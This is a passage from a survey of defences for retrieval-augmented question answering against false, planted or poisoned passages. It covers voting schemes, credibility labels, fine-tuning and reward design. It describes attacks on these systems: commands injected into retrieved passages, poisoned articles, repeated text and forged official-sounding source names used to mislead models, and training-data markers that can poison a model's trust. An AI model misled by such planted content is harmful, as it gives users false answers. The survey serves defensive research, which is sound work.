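The guarantee holds only when useful, sound passages outnumber planted ones. When five of the ten passages could be false, Xiang and colleagues could no longer guarantee any answer. Hwang and colleagues' table shows the same weakness: RobustRAG scores below ordinary RAG with five bad sources, and below the model answering without retrieval with seven. RobustRAG also gives each passage a vote, so a source with three passages on a question can have three votes.

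*Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) varies the question instead of separating the sources. If somebody has changed Barack Obama's birthplace on his Wikipedia page, other pages, such as his mother's, may still have it right. GPT-3 therefore writes about ten different questions with the same answer as the original, and the system retrieves 100 passages for each. It keeps the answer to the original question if that answer appears in more than five passages. Otherwise, it discards any answer to the new questions that fails the same test and takes a vote among the rest.

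With 100 poisoned articles, the method answered 33.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 13.8% for the baseline. The test included only questions that the model had answered correctly before the poisoning. The method relies on facts that appear in many places, so Weller and colleagues expect it to work less well for little-known subjects. It also treats repetition as evidence, so copied claims can distort its answers.

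### Adding reliability to the guarantee

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) combines separate answers with information about reliability, which can be a score or a passage's position in the search results. The basic version works in four steps.

1. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system drops passages that yield "I don't know".
2. A small classifier checks every pair of answers for contradictions.
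3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

The system uses reliability only to break ties. If the two top-ranked passages agree but contradict three lower-ranked ones that also agree, it keeps the three.

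If the classifier makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the passages are false, the chosen set contains exactly the sound passages. Shen and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect classifier and at most a fifth of the passages false, the probability that a false one gets into the set shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. This result requires the classifier's error rates to stay below certain limits, one of which gets stricter with more passages. With eight sound passages, the classifier can wrongly report a contradiction between two sound answers in at most about 6% of cases, and with 80, in at most 0.6%. The classifier they use is 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one, but these scores don't show whether it meets the limits for answers to the same question.

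A second version makes more use of reliability and can handle more passages. It draws two passages at random, with more reliable passages more likely to be chosen, and has the model answer from them. It repeats this 20 times and applies the contradiction test to the 20 answers. In the experiments, each of 50 passages had 0.9 times the weight of the one ranked above it.

These weights explain much of the result. The first-ranked passage appears in about four of the 20 draws, while the last-ranked one has only about a 2% chance of appearing. On questions about recent news, Mistral 7B answered 72% correctly without an attack, 72% with an injected command in the last passage and 54% with one in the first. Shen and colleagues also report that accuracy declines slowly even when an attacker controls the bottom 40% of the passages, but those 20 passages together have less than 4% of the weight, so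 the system seldom draws them.

The method therefore depends on whether a high rank indicates reliability. Shen and colleagues argue that a high position is hard to fake because search engines have become more resistant to manipulation over more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because they consider it open to manipulation. Rank is even weaker evidence of reliability when the retriever sorts only by similarity.

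### Why long answers are hard to vote on

Counting votes requires answers that match. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" can count as the same answer, but two biographies of the same person will differ in wording, length and choice of facts. A source may also give the right birth date but the wrong employer, and a vote on the whole text would accept or reject both.

RobustRAG has two ways around this. One counts the keywords in the separate answers, keeps those that occur often enough and has the model write a new answer from them alone. The other works during decoding, by adding up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next word when it reads each passage separately. If no word has a clear lead, the system uses the word that the model would choose without any passages. Both methods limit how much a planted passage can contribute, but they lose detail. On a test that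 asked for short biographies, Mistral 7B scored 78.4 out of 100 with ordinary RAG, 64.8 with keywords and 71.2 with the better of the two decoding variants.

ReliabilityRAG avoids most of this loss because it uses the separate answers only to select passages. The table shows Shen and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini with ten passages. GPT-4o scored the biographies from 0 to 100.

| Method | Natural Questions, no attack | Attack in first passage | Biographies, no attack | Attack in last passage |
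|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 66.6% | 31.2% | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60.4% | 57.6% | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 80.1 | 79.0 |

The attacks injected commands, which tend to produce answers that clearly differ from the rest. A biography with one altered date might not be detected as a contradiction. The false passage would then reach the final prompt and could again influence how the model reads the other passages.

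Questions that combine facts from several sources cause a related problem. If one source names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone can answer where the film's director was born, so both should abstain. Hwang and colleagues used only HotpotQA questions that a single passage can answer, so their results don't cover this case. Reading passages in groups helps a little. With groups of three, RobustRAG's decoding method no longer lost any accuracy on news questions when there was no attack. But ten passages then give only four votes, and one planted passage controls a quarter of them.

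Hwang and colleagues suggest dividing a long task into short questions, such as a person's age and place of residence. RA-RAG would take a vote on each question, and a model would write the full text from the winning answers. They haven't tested this. The amount of computation would rise with the number of questions, and the final text could include only facts that the questions covered.

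## Putting source details and credibility labels in the prompt

Voting suits short answers and requires a separate model call for each source. Putting all the passages in one prompt, each labeled with its credibility or source, takes less computation and works for answers of any length. The labels add only a few words per passage. But the model still reads every false passage and may ignore the labels.

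### What a label can contain

The table shows possible labels for the forum post in the ibuprofen example.

| Kind of label | Sample | What the model still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric score | Credibility: 2 out of 10 | How low a score must be before it matters |
| Level | Low credibility | How far to discount the passage |
| Source name | Source: Everyday Pain Forum | Whether this source is reliable |
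| Source type | Source type: user-generated text | How reliable such sources usually are |
| Date | Published: March 4, 2019 | Whether the advice has changed since then |
| Instruction | If passages disagree, follow those with high credibility. | Whether the passages disagree |

The prompt can include a credibility score or level that the system has already assigned, or it can give the source's name, type or date and leave the model to infer credibility. The model's training data may include a lot about a national newspaper and nothing about a small forum. Schlichtkrull's background checks are a longer kind of label.

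A system can combine several of these. Pan and colleagues put a credibility level before each news article and the article's date after it. One of their questions is about a recent recall of some 30,000 pounds of food. Two articles from November 2023 about Tyson's chicken nuggets are labeled "high", and three from 2019 about recalls by other companies are labeled "low". The 2019 articles may be accurate but are out of date, which the model can tell from the dates but not from the label.

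They tell the model that each score reflects a passage's relevance and accuracy, and instruct it to combine the passages and their credibility in its answer. They don't specify what it should do when one passage marked "high" contradicts three marked "low".

### Early tests

In 2024, Pan and colleagues tested these labels on six models that had not been trained to use them. The table shows exact match (EM) scores without and with labels for five of the models. On the news quiz, three-quarters of the articles were fake, and the labels marked the fakes "low".

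| Model | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | EvolvingTempQA | News quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.4% → 18.2% | 36.8% → 40.2% | 57.9% → 67.3% | 23.1% → 40.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 16.0% → 14.0% | 31.2% → 17.6% | 43.3% → 48.6% | 17.9% → 21.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 11.6% → 9.1% | 29.6% → 26.6% | 56.7% → 64.2% | 22.9% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.6% → 10.2% | 27.0% → 26.8% | 59.8% → 67.9% | 20.4% → 31.5% |
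| LLaMA-2-13B | 16.4% → 16.4% | 37.0% → 38.4% | 49.5% → 52.0% | 20.4% → 22.7% |

The sixth model, LLaMA-2-70B, is left out because Pan and colleagues report its news score without credibility labels as 43.0% in one place and 19.2% in another. It scored 27.9% with labels, so the labels either lowered its score by 15.1 percentage points or raised it by 8.7.

Labels helped every model handle outdated news but often made results worse on questions that need several steps, probably because the labels for those questions came from a retriever's relevance scores. A passage that supplies the second step of an answer may have little in common with the question, so the retriever labels it "low", and a model that follows the label ignores a passage it needs.

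The gains on the news quiz are less certain than they look. Each question had four options, so guessing would give about 25%, and without labels most models scored below that. When Pan and colleagues removed the low-credibility articles, which should have left only genuine ones, ChatGPT still scored just 29.1%. Something besides the fake articles must have lowered the scores, possibly the way the test matched answers. The labeled and unlabeled prompts also differed in more than the labels, since only the unlabeled one included an instruction to select one of the four options.

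Labels can also change how much a model writes. With labels, LLaMA-2-70B's answers on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, became three times as long and its score rose from 31.6% to 49.2%. Pan and colleagues' looser scoring rule gives longer answers an advantage.

With labels, ChatGPT's score also fell as the share of fake articles rose, from 60.4% when half were fake to 58.8% at two-thirds and 40.8% at three-quarters. The labels were equally accurate throughout, so the larger share of fake articles seems to have outweighed them.

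### Dependence on the model

Deng and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how models handle false information. They gave each model four Wikipedia passages and one false passage, each with a credibility score from 1 to 10. The table shows exact match (EM) under the strict rule on 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Questions and model | No false passage | False passage, no scores | Ideal scores | Estimated scores |
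|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen1.5-7B | 27.6% | 10.5% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| Natural Questions, Llama2-13B | 28.9% | 11.9% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| Natural Questions, Llama3-8B | 33.1% | 16.0% | 29.9% | 24.2% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen1.5-7B | 55.3% | 25.0% | 27.4% | 29.7% |
| TriviaQA, Llama2-13B | 62.5% | 28.0% | 23.1% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 64.3% | 36.8% | 53.5% | 49.5% |

On Natural Questions, putting ideal credibility scores in the prompt restored about four-fifths of the accuracy that Llama3-8B had lost to the false passage. Llama2-13B regained almost none of its lost accuracy, and on TriviaQA it did worse with ideal scores than with no scores. Qwen1.5-7B did slightly better on both datasets with estimated scores, which were less accurate, than with ideal ones. This suggests that it made little use of either kind.

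Llama3-8B is the smaller of the two Llama models, so size doesn't explain the difference. It is also newer, and its training probably made it better at following details in a prompt, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Developers therefore have to test labels on the model they use, and again after changing models.

These experiments also allow a comparison between labeling passages and removing them, using the same model. With Deng and colleagues' estimated scores, removal did better in all six comparisons. The gap was large for Llama2-13B on TriviaQA (54.4% to 20.5%) and smaller for Llama3-8B (57.7% to 49.5%). In Pan and colleagues' results, removal did better for all six untrained models on EvolvingTempQA, while on the three sets of multi-step questions each approach did better in nine of 18 comparisons. The case for keeping passages and labeling them is stronger the better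 the model uses labels and the more the answer depends on passages that a rough score might exclude.

### Three levels or ten

A ten-point scale can convey more information than three levels can, but only if the scores are accurate and the model can interpret small differences. Pan and colleagues chose three levels to keep the labels simple and tolerate some errors. With scores from 0 to 9, 12 of 16 results got worse. LLaMA-2-7B fell from 37.6% to 28.5% on HotpotQA, and all four models lost between 1.3 and 3.3 points on EvolvingTempQA.

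All four improvements occurred where a model had scored lower with the three levels than without labels. For example, LLaMA-2-7B's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell from 31.2% without labels to 17.6% with levels, but was 26.4% with numbers. On HotpotQA, LLaMA-2-7B and Vicuna-7B scored within half a point of their unlabeled results when given numbers. Numbers may have influenced these models less than words such as "low", which would weaken both the benefit of good labels and the harm of bad ones. This doesn't explain ChatGPT's result on MuSiQue, where it scored 23.6% with numbers, higher than with levels or without labels.

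These results are a reason to start with a few named levels. But they come from relevance scores and old models, so they don't rule out a finer scale for current models.

### Asking the model to reason about the labels

Pan and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought prompt, which makes the model write out its reasoning before answering. They told the model to analyze each document's content and credibility, look for discrepancies, and emphasize information from credible documents.

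This raised ChatGPT's score on the news quiz from 40.8% to 45.0%, about the same as a 7-billion-parameter model that Pan and colleagues had trained to use labels. ChatGPT improved more on EvolvingTempQA, from 67.3% to 80.6%, and on MuSiQue, from 18.2% to 26.2%. All five untrained models in this test improved on the news quiz, by 2 to 11 points. But LLaMA-2-13B got worse on five of the seven datasets, so reasoning can also lead a weak model to a wrong answer.

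The experiment did not test reasoning without labels, so some of the improvement may come from comparing the passages more carefully, which would help even without labels. This matters for newer models, many of which reason by default before answering.

### Preferences between named sources

In the 2024 tests, each passage came with a ready-made credibility judgment. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) examined what models do when they get only the name of the source.

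The questions were about 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, so that a model couldn't know the right answer from training. For each question, the model saw two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail. There were 7,440 such pairs. The sources were also fictional and were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media accounts. In one example, the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as August 14, 1987, and a social media user called @AthleticStub3286 gives it as October 15, 1986.

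The model had to choose between answers A and B. Schuster and colleagues recorded the probability it gave each answer, first without sources and then with them, and calculated

preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 without sources, and 0.65 when A comes from a registry and answer B from a social media account, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any preference the model had for the answer itself. Many models also favor the first table they are given, or the second, regardless of source, so each pair was shown in both orders.

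The 13 models came from four families of open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3. Their choices largely agreed:

- Every model preferred information with a source to information marked "No source available".
- The overall ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second, followed by private individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.
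- Every model preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. When the same large numbers appeared as article IDs, the preference disappeared, so the models were responding to popularity and not just to big numbers.
- Academic titles, age, sex and closeness to the place in question had only weak effects.

The ranking held when Schuster and colleagues reworded the instruction or changed the answer symbols. The preference for any source over none was less stable. When they left the other table's source line blank and removed the mention of sources from the instruction, most models still favored tables attributed to institutions, though less strongly. Naming an individual made some models more likely to favor a table and others less likely. The words "No source available" had evidently made models less likely to favor the table they labeled. A RAG system that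 prints "source unknown" beside some passages may therefore inadvertently reduce their influence.

The models seldom declined to choose when given a third option, "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 gave it an average probability below 10% when the tables had no sources, even though nothing in the prompt could settle the question. Adding sources changed this probability only slightly for most models. Qwen2.5-32B gave the option the highest probability without sources, 59.4%, which fell to 45.8% with them. All the models still ranked sources consistently when this option was available.

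### Stated judgments and actual choices

To find out how models treat sources, Schuster and colleagues asked them questions such as which of two sources they would rate higher for credibility, with no conflicting facts in the prompt. They compared the answers with the models' actual choices for 15 pairs of source types or features in each of the 13 models, or 195 cases.

In 139 cases, the stated preference was in the same direction as the actual one and significantly stronger. In 38 cases, or 19%, it was in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favored young people over old people when resolving conflicts but rated old people higher when asked. Stated judgments also varied less between models than choices did.

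A model may rate a government agency far above a forum and still give the agency's passage only a little extra weight when it answers. The credibility scores a model gives to source names are therefore a poor guide to how it weighs passages when those names appear in a prompt, though the scores may be useful as inputs to a ranking or a vote.

### Repetition against credibility

Schuster and colleagues next set one government source against social media accounts that repeated the opposing claim. In the first version, two accounts each had a copy of the same table. All 13 models now favored the accounts' answer, with an average shift of 33.9 points from the result without repetition.

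This could be a sensible response to a second source, so they tested two variations. When one table listed both accounts as its sources, the models kept their preference for the government, and the average shift was only 6.2 points. When the same account appeared twice with identical tables, the shift was 30.0 points, even though there was no second source. The models were responding mainly to repeated text, not to the number of sources.

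Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition moved their choices back toward the government source, but in most cases didn't restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition more by training one small model further.

Retrieved passages often contain copied text, so it is practical to merge near-identical passages and list all their sources beside a single copy. Merging worked well in this experiment, where the copies were exact. Real articles overlap only partly, and ten differently worded posts that spread one rumor are much harder to merge.

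The study's setup was simpler than a working RAG system. The conflicting values were equally plausible, the sources had no history, and the models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. The models are also well behind the best available today. Other models may rank sources in the same order, but the strength of their preferences could be quite different.

### Instructions on trusting documents

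In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind TrustRAG, tested instructions on 15 systems, including stronger commercial models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. They changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer, then counted how often a system gave that answer to questions it had answered correctly without any documents.

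Each system was tested under two separate instructions, one strict and one soft. Under the strict instruction, the model was to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth" and answer from them even if they seemed mistaken. Under the soft one, it was to prefer its own knowledge if the documents contradicted well-known facts. The table shows the share of misled answers on TriviaQA. The search agents are models trained by trial and error to use a search engine, but the search engine was switched off for this test.

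| System | Strict instruction | Soft instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 20.3% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| Average of seven commercial and other API models | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Average of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Average of four search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Every system was misled more often under the strict instruction. The gap averaged 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points on three sets of questions, and results were similar on medical exam questions in English and Chinese. In a smaller test, rewording the two instructions changed the gap little. The stronger models were misled less often, but one sentence in the prompt still more than doubled how often GPT-5.6 was misled.

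With unaltered passages, the seven API models were about 90% accurate under either instruction, so the strict wording had no clear benefit to offset its harm. However, these models could already answer most of the questions. The soft instruction is likely to do worse where a model's memory is out of date, because a correct report of a recent change would contradict what the model learned. Zhou and colleagues tested for this problem separately, using two small models and 500 trivia questions. For questions that the models had got wrong from memory, the test found no clear difference in how often sound documents led to the right answer. This result is only weak evidence about news, because trivia changes slowly.

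Both instructions also treat all the documents alike. The soft one helps the model resist a false passage only by getting it to rely more on its own memory. An instruction to follow the more credible of two conflicting passages could help with facts the model never learned, but *RAG-Stress* doesn't include credibility labels or source names, so its results don't show how well GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.6 would use them.

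### Information or a cue

A credibility label can give the model useful information, for example that a site has published many false claims, which the model can weigh against what the passage contains. It can also act only as a cue, so that the model gives more weight to anything from a "registry" or an "institute" because the name sounds official.

The results of *Whose Facts Win?* fit both descriptions. The Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights is fictional, so no model could know its track record. Preferring it to an anonymous account is still reasonable for a date of birth, since registries record births. It is less reasonable for hair color, which is also in the dataset, and an average over all details can't show whether the models made this distinction. The preference for popular sources is harder to defend, since popular sources can be inaccurate, as Dong and colleagues found with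 gossip sites.

Schuster and colleagues report that, for Gemma-3-4B, attributing a table to a government source gave it a 29.6-point advantage over a table with no source, but only a 3.4-point advantage over one attributed to a social media account. In this small model, having a named source mattered far more than which source was named. An attacker can easily add a name to a forged document, and a model that responds this way would favor the forgery nearly as much as a document from a real agency.

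Numeric scores give clearer evidence that a label can provide useful information, because a bare 1 or 10 has no official-sounding name attached. In Deng and colleagues' test, such scores raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 16.0% to 29.9%. However, the model can't check the scores, so it may follow a wrong one just as readily.

A more direct test would give a reputable source a poor record and an obscure source a good one. For example, the prompt could state that a health institute had retracted six of its last ten reports, while a little-known blog had a clean record over the same period. A model that uses labels as information should shift toward the blog's answer, while one that responds to names should keep the institute's. A developer can run this test on a few dozen questions before deciding whether to show the model names, scores or both.

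## Fine-tuning models to discount low-credibility passages

Models vary in how well they use a credibility label in the prompt, and some ignore it. A developer who can change a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples with these labels. Pan and colleagues did this with three small open models (LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B) and named the method Credibility-aware Generation (CAG).

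### The training recipe

Pan and colleagues convert existing question-answering data in four steps.

1. They collect questions, answers and documents from seven datasets. These include HotpotQA, a set of medical research questions called PubMedQA, and conversations with ChatGPT.
2. A retriever scores whole documents and single sentences for how well they match the question. The scores become "high", "medium" or "low", either by dividing their range into three equal parts or by putting the same number of texts in each level.
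3. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labeled passages and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to the passages and their credibility. This explanation replaces the original answer in the training data.
4. The model learns to reproduce the explanation from the question and the labeled passages.

The last step uses the ordinary loss for training language models. With yᵢ as the i-th token of the explanation, training minimizes

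L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, (c₁, d₁), …, (cₙ, dₙ), y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

This formula does not penalize the model for relying on a passage marked "low". The model learns to use the labels only as far as they help it predict the next word of the explanation.

GPT-3.5 is given the correct answer, so it doesn't have to choose which passages to rely on. Its explanation must reach that answer even if the retriever has marked the passage containing it "low". Such examples should teach the model that it can still use a passage labeled "low", but Pan and colleagues don't report how common they are. They say the training set has about 15,000 examples, but the datasets they list add up to 27,440. The smaller figure probably leaves out PubMedQA, without which the total is 14,888.

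### From irrelevant passages to false ones

A retriever can label passages for relevance in any dataset with almost no effort, but labeling them for truth would require false passages and someone to check them. So in CAG's training data, "low" means that a passage has little to do with the question. The news quiz that Pan and colleagues use as a test instead applies "low" to fake articles that are exactly on topic, so a model that had only become better at noticing irrelevant text would not improve on the quiz.

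Pan and colleagues conclude from their results on dated and fake news that the model's skill at discounting low-credibility passages carries over to situations it never met in training. However, the model can carry over only the rule of giving less weight to text marked "low". The training gives it no practice in recognizing fake articles, so it still depends on someone else to mark them correctly.

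This rule is general enough to cover the method's other suggested uses. A travel assistant could mark documents "high" when they match the user's profile, which has nothing to do with whether they are true, and a company could mark its private data "high" and public data "low".

### Results against a control

As a control, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on the same data with the original answers and no credibility labels, then included the labels when testing it. The table shows exact match (EM) under their looser rule.

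| Test set | Control, given labels | CAG-7B | CAG-13B | CAG-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 37.2% | 50.9% | 51.4% | 50.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 33.4% | 57.8% | 60.4% | 54.0% |
| MuSiQue | 20.4% | 34.0% | 40.8% | 38.4% |
| EvolvingTempQA | 58.9% | 82.6% | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| News quiz, 75% fake | 38.3% | 44.2% | 48.3% | 61.3% |

CAG-7B leads the control by 14 to 24 points on the first four sets. On the news quiz, where the labels mark false information, it leads by only 5.9 points, or 28 of 480 questions.

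Even this lead is uncertain, because a second table in the paper gives the control about 42% on the same test, which cuts the lead to roughly two points. In that table, the control is slightly ahead when fewer articles are fake, scoring 48.1% against 47.3% when half are fake and 47.7% against 46.5% when two-thirds are. For LLaMA-2-7B, there is little evidence that credibility training protects against fake news better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions.

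CAG-Mistral-7B did much better, but Pan and colleagues trained no Mistral control. The untrained Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 31.5% with labels, so the whole training procedure is associated with a gain of 30 points. With LLaMA-2-7B, the untrained model scored 21.3% and the control 38.3%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of CAG-7B's gain. A large part of Mistral's gain may likewise be unrelated to credibility.

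Fine-tuning helped most when bad passages outnumbered good ones. On EvolvingTempQA, CAG-Mistral-7B beat Mistral-7B-Instruct by 2.8 points when 40% of the passages were irrelevant or outdated. At 80%, it led by 15.6 points, because Mistral-7B-Instruct's score had dropped while CAG-Mistral-7B's had not.

### Labels or explanations

Pan and colleagues trained CAG with labeled passages and long explanations, and the control with neither. They did not train the two other models needed to separate the effects of labels and explanations: one with labels and short answers, and one with explanations but no labels.

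Answer length may explain some of the other results that suggest the explanations matter a lot. On ASQA's ambiguous questions, CAG-7B scored 49.6% and the control 30.5%, but CAG-7B's answers were about 28 times as long, which is an advantage under the looser rule. Vicuna-7B, which also writes long answers, scored 49.0% without credibility training.

Reasoning can also help a model that has not been fine-tuned on labels. When Vicuna-7B was prompted to analyze the labeled passages before answering, its score rose from 27.9% to 39.2% on the news quiz, from 64.2% to 76.6% on EvolvingTempQA and from 26.6% to 50.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. These gains closed roughly 70% of the gap to CAG-7B. Reasoning closed less than half of the gap on MuSiQue and lowered Vicuna-7B's score on HotpotQA, so CAG's training does more than teach a model to reason at length.

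CAG-7B responds to its labels, since its score on MuSiQue nearly doubles when they mark the right passages. But Pan and colleagues report no test without labels, which would have shown how much the model depends on them. Deng and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how much the credibility scores influence the answer, which works poorly for a fine-tuned model because it may simply have become better at answering questions.

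### Training a model to detect altered passages

A model can also learn to produce a credibility signal of its own. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, worked with FiD, a model that first reads each passage separately, together with the question, and then writes an answer from all of these readings. They added a small classifier that judges from each reading whether somebody has altered the passage. FiD and the classifier train together on the sum of three losses:

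L = L(answer) + L(classification) + L(contrast)

The first measures errors in the answer, and the second measures errors in classifying single passages. The third compares altered and original passages for the same question, so that the classifier doesn't label every passage as original just because most are.

Hong and colleagues made false passages by replacing the correct answer with a random name of the same kind, such as Kobe Bryant for Michael Jordan. The table shows exact match (EM) scores on Natural Questions, with five passages per question, by the share of passages altered.

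| Model | 0% | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 63.3% | 47.7% | 40.0% | 30.6% |
| FiD with classifier | 63.2% | 51.8% | 45.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.2% | 45.0% | 37.8% | 24.2% |
| GPT-3.5, told to find altered passages | 54.2% | 45.6% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| GPT-3.5, given the classifier's verdicts | 56.3% | 49.2% | 41.6% | 28.6% |

When a quarter of the passages were altered, 96% of those the classifier flagged were false, but it missed about a third of the false ones. Only 32% of the passages that GPT-3.5 flagged on its own were false. The small classifier can therefore help a model that its users cannot retrain. But when 35% of the passages were altered, GPT-3.5 answered fewer questions correctly with the passages and the classifier's verdicts than the 36.8% it answered correctly from memory.

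The classifier may also have learned to spot clumsy editing. In 27.5% of the altered passages that Hong and colleagues examined, the new name clashed with the surrounding text. One sentence, for example, named Patrick Denham as the founder of Victoria's Secret but still said his wife was Gaye Raymond. They therefore had GPT-3.5 rewrite passages more smoothly for training and GPT-4 do the same for testing. FiD's gain from the classifier on Natural Questions shrank to between 1.2 and 2.3 points, although GPT-3.5 still gained 5.5 to 8.6. The classifier could handle both kinds of alteration only if it was trained on both.

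### Trust learned from marked text

Models can learn to recognize signs of reliability in their training text even when nobody tells them what the signs mean. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people invented names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions of these names and on questions about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for correct definitions and the other only for wrong ones.

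In a second stage, the model saw only definitions of new names, each marked with one of the strings. All of these definitions were correct. The model later answered questions about the new names better when the definition had carried the string that marked reliable definitions earlier. The effect was small but clear across 20 runs, and it was stronger in larger models.

The learned trust could override other evidence. When the strings correctly marked a definition's reliability only 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the trusted string more than correct ones with the distrusted string, even though its training questions contradicted the wrong definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that false material could poison a model in this way if other common text seems to support it, as with a popular conspiracy theory. A publisher could presumably also build a good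 record and then exploit it.

These were toy datasets, and one result remains unexplained. When asked directly who a new name referred to, the model did better with a third string it had never seen than with the trusted one. The effect also concerns what a model stores in its weights during training. It did not occur when the definitions were in the prompt, where a RAG system puts its passages.

### Rewarding good use of sources

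CAG trains the model to imitate explanations. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers of its own, a formula called the reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often train search agents this way.

The simplest reward checks only the final answer. For example, Search-R1 uses exact match (*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, 2025). Such a reward cannot distinguish an answer based on retrieved evidence from one based on the model's memory (*SOAR*, 2026). It also gives the same reward to a correct answer whether it came from a forum post or a health agency.

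Other rewards take account of evidence. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for well-cited reasoning, but only when the final answer is correct. *STAMP* (2026) notes that a single reward for the whole search credits every step equally, and instead looks for the step that first turned up the verified evidence. For agents that write research reports, *Dr.Credit* (2026) bases 70% of the reward on the report's quality and 15% on its citations:

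citation reward = 0.4 × valid references + 0.6 × support for claims

The first term is the share of references that point to something the agent retrieved. The second measures how well the cited pages support the claims. Neither measures whether the pages are reliable, so a false forum post can receive a full score as long as it supports the report's claims.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, come closer to rewarding judgment about sources. A model checks each answer in order:

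1. Does the main claim cite a relevant document?
2. Do at least two cited sources support it?
3. Do those sources go back to independent evidence?
4. If the retrieved sources conflict, does the answer notice?
5. Does the answer avoid overstating or understating an agreement, or say which sources disagree?
6. In a conflict, does it weigh the sources' authority, dates and consistency?

The answer's grade is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it fails none. The reward is (grade − 1) / 6. Zhao and colleagues first graded 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed a correctness test. The citations in 85 of them (33%) failed the third check because they did not rest on independent evidence.

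They then trained a model with 4 billion parameters to do the grading, and used its grades as the only reward in training Qwen3-8B. The documents were fixed in advance, so Qwen3-8B learned only how to write answers from them. On 512 questions, the average grade from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Much of this rise comes from the simplest checks. The number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20, and raising 166 answers from grade 1 to grade 3 would account for about half of the improvement. More demanding skills also improved, as the share of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19% to 40%. But authority counts only in the last check, which an answer reaches after it has found and attributed a conflict. The reward also didn't measure correctness, so the higher grades don't show that more answers were true.

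### Learning to obey the label

Training can make a model rely too heavily on trust labels, even if the reward doesn't use them. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and several pieces of evidence, with each source labeled as high, medium, low or unknown trust. The model had to judge whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, state its confidence, and say whether it needed more evidence. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels but kept the evidence the same.

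In their view, the swap should change the model's confidence and its requests for more evidence, but not its verdict. Both almost always moved in the intended direction. But in the main test, Qwen3-8B also changed 10.5% of its verdicts, counting cases where its confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. After a short round of reinforcement learning on 311 claims, it changed 15.0%.

The likely cause is that every claim from a low-trust source in the training data was false, so a model could earn rewards by relying on the trust label instead of the evidence. CAG's data may allow a similar shortcut, because passages that match the question well are more likely to contain the answer.

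CAG is meant to teach models to use the label to choose an answer. When two passages contradict each other and nothing in the text shows which is right, following the more reliable source is sensible, yet Su and colleagues count a change of verdict as a fault. This objection applies to many of the changes they found. After training, most of Qwen3-8B's changes were to or from "not enough information", and outright reversals had fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%.

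After training, 74% of the smaller Qwen3-4B's reversals occurred where no source was initially labeled low and the swap lowered all the high labels together. Su and colleagues argue that no reasonable weighting of the evidence explains a switch between "supported" and "refuted" in these cases. Their argument is weaker where a source labeled medium was also present, because that source would then outrank the others.

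Their remedy is to train the model on every claim twice, once with the original labels and once with them swapped, and to reward it for giving the same verdict both times. In the main test, this lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's rate of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% without lowering accuracy. It had no detectable effect on the larger model and didn't reduce reversals in either model. It would also be the wrong training for a system that should favor reliable sources, because it teaches the model to ignore the labels when reaching a verdict.

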